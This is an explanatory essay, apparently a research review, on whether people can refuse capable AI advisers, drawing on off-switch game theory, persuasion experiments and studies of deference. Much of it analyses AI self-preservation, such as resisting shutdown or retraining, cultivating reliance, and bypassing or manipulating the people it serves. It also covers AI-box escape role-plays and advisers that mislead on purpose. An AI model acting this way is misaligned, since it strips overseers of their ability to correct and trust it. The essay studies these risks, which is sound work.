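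In the model, reliance measures how exposed a person is to bad advice. In Oberman's example, a person chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Left alone, she always does the hard task. If her reliance is 0.47 and the adviser recommends the easy task, she can count on only 0.53 per round. If the adviser recommends the hard task, she still gets the full 1, but this would fall to 0.53 if the adviser switched to recommending the easy one. In both cases she has the same right to refuse and has lost the same amount of her ability to use it.

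### What a limit or a reset would achieve

Oberman uses the model to test some safeguards. One is a pre-release check that no single message can shift a person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes, because a person who follows 5 per cent of advice can't be moved by more than 5 per cent. Messages still pass as her reliance climbs to 90 per cent, so the check gives no warning of the increase.

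A cap on influence does better, provided that nothing in the conversation can raise it. A hospital might cap reliance at 10 per cent by having its doctors decide nine cases in ten without seeing the system's advice. Oberman proves that a cap limits how much value a person can lose even to the worst possible adviser, but the limit is loose. She can lose at most a share c/(1 − g) of the value she could have achieved, where c is the cap and g is the discount factor. If g is 0.9, a cap of 5 per cent still allows a loss of up to half. A small influence can do so much damage because one bad step may spoil every later round.

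Irreversible decisions show this most clearly. Suppose the cap is 1 per cent and the adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake in every round. The chance that the person has made it after 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. She has probably made the mistake even though she refused nearly all the advice. A cap that leaves room for reliance to grow also gives the adviser a reason to encourage it up to the limit.

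A reset instead removes the adviser's reason to cultivate reliance, if it comes early enough, as in the 15-round sessions. It doesn't undo what people have already done on the adviser's recommendation, and it doesn't protect someone who arrives already inclined to follow whatever the system tells her. It also has to reset the person's reliance, which the memory wipe Oberman describes may not do. An operator can delete everything an assistant has stored about a user without changing her habit of following it. If the habit survives from one session to the next, so does the incentive to build it. Both safeguards also make the adviser less useful, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards the history that a long-standing adviser draws on.

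The model assumes that in each round a person either follows the message or does what she would have done anyway. This leaves out an important third option, which is to use the advice to make a different choice. A driver told to leave the motorway may guess that there is a jam ahead and choose a third route. She is using the adviser without handing over the decision. Many experts presumably use advice this way, so the model probably overstates how much control they lose. It also leaves out things that would make matters worse, such as the loss of skills that people stop practising and changes in what they want. Finally, it treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust a system with their spelling but not with their savings.

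Oberman's paper is a preprint. It contains no data about users, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't estimate its size. Evidence about deference has to come from records of real conversations. Oberman also accepts that the people who set a cap may rely on the adviser too, and that the cap could then drift upwards in a process of gradual disempowerment.

### An adviser unsure of what people want

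An adviser could instead aim at what is good for the person but be unsure what that is. Her refusal would then be evidence about what is good for her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when this uncertainty gives an AI a reason to let people stop it.

In the game, an AI is considering an action whose value to a person may be positive or negative. The AI can act at once without asking her, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but only she knows the action's value.

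Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, on average. If the AI waits for her decision and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that an AI with this aim never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. They point out that the theorem about free information uses the same reasoning, except that here the AI is the listener.

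People make mistakes, which makes waiting for their verdict less valuable. Suppose an action would gain 10 if good and lose 10 if bad, and the AI is 60 per cent sure it is good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person judging the action is wrong a fraction r of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10r, which is better than acting at once only when r is below 0.4. If the AI is instead 95 per cent sure, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI should leave the decision to the person only if she is wrong less often than it would be.

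This is a worrying rule for people advised by something more capable than they are. A system that is right 99 times in 100 would have a reason to bypass, for her own good, anyone who was right 98 times in 100. But the AI has more reason to wait when a mistake would do much more harm than a success would do good. Suppose it is again 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, but the remaining 5 per cent is a chance of losing 100. Acting at once is then worth 4.5 on average, and waiting is better as long as the person errs less than about 34 per cent of the time. The AI would therefore tolerate much worse judges where the possible harm was greater, but only if it had recognised the danger.

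Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a kinder assumption about mistakes, in which people rarely go wrong when much is at stake. If the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, what it gains by waiting is:

σ² · S − |μ| · C

Here μ is the AI's best guess at the action's value to the person, and σ² is the variance, which measures how unsure the AI is. S measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises, and C is the probability that she will overrule the AI's best guess. So the AI has most reason to wait for her decision when it is unsure of an action's value and her decisions depend strongly on that value. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is quite clear what the car should do, and whether the toddler pressed an off switch would have little to do with how well the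 car was driving. Adults can judge more than a toddler can, but the more an adviser's work exceeds what they can follow, the less their approval depends on its quality.

A system that only gives answers cannot reach its off switch, but it can still bypass a person's judgement, for example by leaving out the one fact that would have made her refuse. For such a system, waiting for her decision means presenting a proposal with the best reasons against it. An adviser that was unsure of her interests would gain by including those reasons, because it could learn from her reaction whether the plan was good. This partly resolves the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky. Such an adviser has goals for what happens after it answers, as Yudkowsky wanted, and has a reason not to manipulate the person who asked.

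### What happens when the adviser knows more

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, since people usually consult a capable AI to get information they don't have.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new version of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. She can't see this and can only allow or forbid the code to run. The result is worth:

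| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New version installed | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, she does best to say no when she has the old version, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and yes when she has the new one, where it gains 2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. They do better if the AI runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version. She then knows that any code it asks about is for the new version, and the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she reasons perfectly and they both want the same thing.

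Garber and colleagues also proved a general result about such games. If the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without making the outcome worse. If the AI knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer, even if neither of them knows the whole truth. In Aghion and Tirole's firm, by contrast, an uninformed boss is still asked, and she approves what she can't assess.

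People know more than an adviser mainly about what they want and about some of their own circumstances. That may be a lasting reason for an AI to defer, but it gets weaker as the system learns about a person from her past choices, her messages and the behaviour of people like her. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that their results depend on her decision being the AI's only source of information. If the AI had other sources, it might do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

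If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, she could take every decision herself with no loss. This is a strong argument for advisers that explain themselves, but an adviser may know more than a person could read or understand, and partial explanations don't always help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which letting the two exchange a limited amount of information made the AI defer less, because the exchange made possible new strategies in which the AI sometimes acted alone. Giving the person more information of her own could have the same effect. In all these cases the person has less say, but both sides do at least as well as before in expectation.

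### Whether designers can keep an adviser unsure

Uncertainty may make an AI willing to accept refusal, but Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that building in too much of it makes the AI less useful. An AI that is less sure than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. An overconfident AI, however, is hard to correct. As evidence about people accumulates, less uncertainty is warranted. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the link between uncertainty and accepting refusal, with a proof that an AI dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

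*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants can always do better for her than one that follows her literal orders. A buyer comparing the two would have a reason to prefer the less obedient robot. But this advantage depends on the robot understanding well what she cares about. Because the robot may be wrong about that, Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey and lean towards obeying.

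In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goals by observing her. Such an AI treats a shutdown order as useful information only if its programmers have given it a sound idea of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error leaves the true goal out of the possibilities the AI considers, so the AI loses its reason to obey. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because a mistake about its goals is one of the main reasons people would want to stop an AI. Carey preferred safeguards that depend on fewer things going right, such as one small module that engineers could verify separately.

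### An adviser certain of its goal

An adviser that is certain of its goal, and of how to achieve it, learns nothing from a refusal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. Bostrom gave a version of this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In many situations, an AI with a goal that extends into the future could do more for that goal later if it were still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. Because this holds for many goals, Bostrom thought people could predict the behaviour without knowing an AI's goal.

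He considered it even more basic that an AI would try to keep its goals unchanged. Software can exist in many copies, so losing one may hardly matter. But if people retrain every copy to pursue something else, none is left working towards the original goal.

An adviser can't guard its own power supply, but it can influence the people who control the supply, perhaps by making itself agreeable or hard to replace. Its advice would be least trustworthy when its owners asked whether to retrain it or switch to a competitor, and a self-interested answer could look just like an honest one. But Bostrom's argument applies only if the adviser has a goal that extends into the future. An adviser that aims only to answer the present question well gains nothing by still being in use tomorrow. For the same reason, Oberman's adviser doesn't encourage people to rely on it if its discount factor is low.

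The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that people can predict so much about an AI whose goals they don't know. He worked out what a rational AI would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. It would lean towards keeping its desires unchanged, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later. But he found no general tendency towards self-preservation, because for every set of desires that survival would serve, it would frustrate another set that is equally likely. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that rationality doesn't require an AI to preserve its goals.

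Gallow's objection is a good one against arguments that assume complete ignorance of an AI's goals, but it has less force once people know something about those goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, and a system meant to look after a patient's health for 20 years can do so only while it is running. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a benevolent goal of this kind would protect people's welfare without protecting their veto. An AI certain of its goal and its competence would have no reason to harm the people it served, but it would have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it. It could do that without hurting anyone or removing their right to refuse, though they would never use that right.

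Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks arguments of this kind assume too much. An AI may have many goals, and respect for what people want could be one of them. Survival would help with some of its goals, but that doesn't show that it would resist shutdown after weighing them all. A catastrophe would also badly set back most goals, so an AI that was about to cause one would need rather unusual goals to resist being stopped.

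Thorstad also points out that a request to shut down is itself evidence. He compares it to telling his dog to drop something disgusting it picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once asked, would rather drop it. Likewise, an AI that would prefer to keep running may prefer to stop once someone tells it to, especially if the person is alarmed and explains why.

The off-switch game helps show the limits of this reply. Suppose an AI is 95 per cent sure that an action is good, and the person judging it errs 10 per cent of the time. If she objects, the AI's confidence should fall to about 68 per cent. It should still go ahead if the possible gain and loss are both 10, but not if the possible loss is 100. Her objection can therefore stop a very confident AI when the possible loss is large enough compared with the possible gain. An AI that was completely sure would stay completely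 sure however often she objected, so her objection could stop it only if doing what people ask were among its goals.

It is unclear whether anyone would build an AI with that kind of certainty. Today's language models don't contain an explicit goal with a probability attached, so the off-switch game describes them only by analogy. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad argues that these experiments are too limited to show what a model would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

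Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to remove the motive by training simple agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that gave them more time. They learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but pressed the button in only about half of their runs. Thorstad objects that this lack of preference can make agents much less useful, because they would still choose the shorter run half the time if it offered one coin and the longer run offered a thousand.

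An adviser that answers separate questions would probably lose little from such training, since it seldom needs to keep itself running to give a good answer. But the training wouldn't remove the incentive Oberman describes. An adviser with no preference between running for 50 rounds and running for 500 could still prefer, among runs of 500 rounds, those in which people came to rely on it and rated it more highly.

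## Experiments on persuasion by AI

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can steer even a judge who reasons perfectly. Experiments measure how far an AI can steer ordinary people, and most follow one design. A participant rates her agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, has a text conversation with an AI instructed to persuade her, and then rates her agreement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. If the two groups are similar, and average agreement ends at 60 in the persuasion group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points.

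### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini against people who persuade competitively or professionally. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants were paid volunteers from an online survey platform.

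The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy proposals. The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies by vote, each did about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

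The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or ask them directly which they thought it was. Many may have guessed, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

| Persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
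| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have shifted each estimate. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average, more than the estimated effect of any individual human persuader in the debating experiments.

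Coaching helped the debaters very little. For about eight hours, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly that length and pace, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Making an AI adviser slow down and say less therefore makes it less persuasive, but still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

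### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with either Claude or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Again, nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

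Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and his co-authors describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference because the range for the canvassers' effect is so wide. The AI persuaded more people to give at all, by 6.0 percentage points (2.6 to 9.5), and its donors also gave 12.9 pence more on average. Its advantage therefore came partly from larger gifts, probably from people who would also have given something to a canvasser.

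An overlapping team found a similar pattern with petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and by 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

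This makes the petition results less alarming for anyone relying on people's ability to refuse, because getting sympathetic people to act on what they already believe doesn't overcome a refusal. This kind of persuasion would matter more where people were already tempted by a dangerous step and were holding back only out of caution.

### Facts, training and size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger project on what makes an AI persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with 19 language models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

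A model trained with ten times as much computing power was more persuasive by about 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). The gap was larger, at 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages. The researchers also built a second model to choose, from at least 12 draft replies, the one it predicted would change a person's mind most. This raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points. It lifted one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. So persuasive AI is not limited to the few companies that can afford the largest systems.

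Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight styles of argument. It moved them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The AI's claims became less accurate as it made more of them, which makes it less reassuring that people changed their minds because of evidence. About 81 per cent of all the claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate when instructed to rely on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. These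 combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

People seem to have been persuaded by the number of claims a model made, rather than by false claims in particular. A model instructed to make facts up was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But a model that makes more claims also gets more of them wrong. In the debating experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were free to reject any claim, but they couldn't tell which ones were false.

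### How long the effects last

In the 2025 project, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from the later experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so the human effect may have disappeared. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer made a detectable difference to what they gave.

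*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study with a shorter follow-up, found that two weeks after talking to a chatbot, people's moral judgements were still closer to the position it had argued for. But the comparison covered only about 45 people, and the result could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.043).

The fading of persuasive effects offers less protection when a decision is irreversible, because the person has to be persuaded only until she acts. Requiring people to wait six months before acting on such advice would help a great deal if the AI gave no further advice in the meantime, but an AI that people consult every day could repeat its case before the earlier effect wore off. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset with more than 30,000 turns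 from persuasive conversations held over several sessions, could help them find out.

### What a warning does

Labeling a message as AI-generated is not enough to protect people from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that written messages about policies moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Messages with an AI label were about as persuasive as the rest, even though nearly everyone who saw a label naming the author believed it.

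Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found that an AI label did not reduce persuasion in live conversation, but that showing people the chatbot's instructions did. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it was to hide its purpose. They moved only 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because at least 98 per cent of every group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot.

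A vaguer warning may work almost as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI systems can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. On average, this warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (37 to 59). That percentage is rough because the AI's effect varied a lot between topics, and the average reduction was only 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). Telling people which side the AI would take had no clear additional effect. The warning did not noticeably reduce trust in AI as a whole, so it may not discourage people from using sound advice.

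Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found a less hopeful result among shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when a chatbot promoted them. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

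The most likely reason for the difference is that the shoppers had little to lose. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so someone who knew that the chatbot was promoting a novel might still have liked the sound of it. After the researchers explained everything and offered a dollar in place of the book, only about 5 per cent more of the people in the persuasion groups took the money. A shopper's choice is therefore weak evidence of how hard she would resist a proposal that could hurt her. But the experiment does show how easily steering goes unnoticed, since only 22 per cent of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without the warning reported any bias. When the chatbot was told to be subtle, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), but even fewer noticed the bias.

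In all these experiments, researchers with no stake in the outcome gave people a true warning. A misaligned adviser would not give one, so people would have to stay suspicious on their own, perhaps for years, of a system that was nearly always right. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even an honest notice may lose its effect as people get used to it.

### From a changed opinion to a reversed refusal

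The reassuring claim that people can ignore advice is about someone who has considered a dangerous proposal, rejected it for reasons she can state, and knows that the adviser may want her to reconsider. None of these experiments tested people in that position, and their average results can't easily be used to predict what such a person would do. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 points and the others didn't move at all. The second possibility would be much more worrying if any one of those people could cause the harm alone.

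In the debating experiments, 48 per cent of participants who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. However, someone who started at 45 on the scale needed to move only six points to count as converted. Most people have never studied these policies, and Orchinik and Rand note that contested political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. Participants could also change a rating without any consequences for themselves. An official who has refused to connect an AI to a weapons system would presumably hold her view more firmly and, unlike the participants, could consult colleagues or wait a week.

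Other differences make the experiments too reassuring. The AI had 14 minutes with a stranger who had no reason to trust it, whereas an established adviser would have a long record of being right. The models also argued for positions people had assigned them, but a system with its own aims could choose whom to persuade and when.

How institutions combine individual decisions may matter more than how persuadable each person is. Suppose an adviser could persuade one official in five. If any one of ten officials can approve a proposal alone, the chance that at least one is persuaded is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten must agree, it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The second figure is correct only if the officials are persuaded independently, but an argument that persuades one would probably persuade others. They might also all ask the same adviser whether the argument was sound.

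### The AI-box games

The role-plays that Armstrong cited, known as AI-box games, come closer to this situation. The two players type messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins if he keeps refusing, and he knows from the start that the other player will try to change his mind.

Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002, and by his account both gatekeepers released him. The stake was 10 dollars in the first game and 20 dollars in the second, though Armstrong's paper gives only the 10-dollar figure. People then began to offer thousands. The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying that he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, explaining, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* also lists 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached his own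 opponents and set no time limit.

Little follows from these games, mainly because the players agreed to publish only the outcome. Nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or for a reason that made sense only in a game, such as the thought that a win for the AI would help publicize the danger. Yudkowsky's opponents had also come to him, so they were already interested in the question.

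Yudkowsky played these games to answer people who were sure that no amount of skill could persuade a gatekeeper. If the reported outcomes are accurate, a few of these people were wrong about themselves, and one success was enough to refute such a strong claim. But his two losses show that a forewarned person can hold out against a determined human.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

A much more capable AI might persuade people of almost anything, or it might soon reach the limits of how far people can be persuaded. A contributor to an online discussion, *levels of superpersuasion*, argues for limits, saying that an AI could convince you in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that you should kill your grandmother. Intelligence can't always make up for too little information or too few possible actions. A superhuman chess program would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only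 half its pieces, and an advisory AI is similarly restricted because it can act only through words.

The measured effects of size fit this view fairly well. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a model trained with a thousand times as much would gain only about 5 points. In a report on research into single written messages, Bocconi University says that small models already match human writers and that persuasiveness may be nearing a limit, though conversation and repetition could raise that limit. Newer systems also seem only slightly more persuasive. The better version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in early 2025, and the newer systems in the 2026 experiments moved them by about 13, though the comparison is loose because the issues and instructions differed.

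A commentator quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* offers another argument for a ceiling. If persuasion requires evidence, the commentator reasons, nobody can be persuaded of more than one can reasonably claim about the world. This would be a strong protection if people could check the claims. The participants in these experiments mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, so the limit is closer to what sounds reasonable to the listener, which a more capable system would presumably judge better.

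People who expect no such ceiling point out that salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each strongly influence some listeners, and that a single system could learn all their methods. It could also practise in real conversations. Training a model to persuade takes many of these, but Hackenburg and colleagues got their 2.3 points from about 56,000, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The same technique added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, though, so those models may have less to gain from it.

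The effect of personal knowledge is harder to judge. Giving the AI information about each participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6). This is good evidence that the crude targeting used in political advertising does little. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that has read a person's messages for five years and knows whose approval she wants, what she fears and which arguments have worked on her before. The researchers didn't give their models material of that kind or test repeated persuasion over months. Mass persuasion is also limited in practice because few people will discuss housing policy with an AI for 14 minutes unless they are paid. This limit wouldn't apply to an advisory AI, because people come to it with their own questions.

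Some people who build AI believe there is no useful limit to how persuasive it can become. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote that many people would "get one-shotted" by super-persuasive AI, a gaming term for being defeated by a single attack, and that he might be one of them. He offered no evidence that any such system exists, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out.

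A limit on how persuasive an AI can be would protect people only from requests they could see were terrible. An AI adviser that couldn't talk anyone into murder might still get a tired engineer to approve a harmful software change that looked like all the others, and it would hardly need to be persuasive to do so.

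## Experiments on rejecting advice from a better-informed adviser

The tired engineer would refuse the change if she recognised that it was harmful. Whether people can recognise bad advice depends partly on how often they and the adviser are each right. By simple arithmetic, a person who disagrees with a much better adviser is usually wrong.

### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a person and an adviser answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. The adviser is right 98 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent.

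| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 784 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 196 | 4 |

The person and her adviser disagree on 212 of the 1,000 questions. The adviser is right on 196 of those, or about 92 per cent, so if she overrode it every time, she would correct 16 mistakes and make 196 new ones. Overriding helps only on questions where she is more reliable than the adviser, such as what she wants. On most other questions, a disagreement is mainly evidence that she has made a mistake.

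She has more reason to refuse when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose she and the adviser each judge whether a proposed step is safe, and half of all proposed steps are dangerous. If the adviser calls a step safe and she thinks it is dangerous, she has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being right. She should still refuse if taking a dangerous step would do more than about 12 times as much harm as giving up a safe one. But if only one step in a hundred is dangerous, she would turn down about 1,200 safe steps for every dangerous one she stopped that the adviser had missed. That could be worth it to prevent a catastrophe, but an employer who saw only the 1,200 lost opportunities would probably replace her with somebody less cautious.

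An adviser that deliberately misled her on one question in 1,000 would be very hard to catch. It would also make about 20 honest mistakes on those questions, and that number could easily be 15 or 25 by chance, so one more would not stand out even if she later learned every correct answer. It could also choose a question she was likely to get wrong, and then she wouldn't disagree.

In this calculation, she only compares her conclusion with the adviser's. Real people can also look at the adviser's reasons, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. How much this helps depends on whether they check.

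### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

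In the first experiment, 359 people each worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult the chatbot. That group did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

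The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Participants without a chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with one scored 71.0 per cent on puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, they scored about 51 per cent, slightly better than people without a chatbot, even though theirs was wrong half the time. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more puzzles where the chatbot was wrong were not noticeably less confident.

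Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, so trusting it was not foolish. If it had been right 98 per cent of the time, as they may have assumed, they would have done well to copy it. The ease of the check is more worrying. A 10-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more add up to $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem. People who skip a check that takes five seconds are unlikely to spend a day checking a long technical plan.

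Money and feedback helped people reject wrong answers in another of the experiments, which had 450 online participants. The researchers paid about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, it is unclear which made the difference, and this kind of feedback is possible only if somebody else knows the right answer.

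A time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made little difference to how often people adopted wrong answers (72.3 per cent with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it). Individual differences mattered more. People with greater trust in AI were more likely to adopt wrong answers in the first experiment, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### People who ignore right answers

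People also lose by rejecting good advice. Participants in the first experiment overrode only 7.3 per cent of the right answers they had asked for, and in the second, those without a time limit failed to adopt about 20 per cent. But many people hardly asked. In the experiment with pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave compared those who consulted the chatbot at most once with those who consulted it at least twice:

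| Percentage of puzzles solved | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely asked, no pay or feedback | 47.6 | 41.9 |
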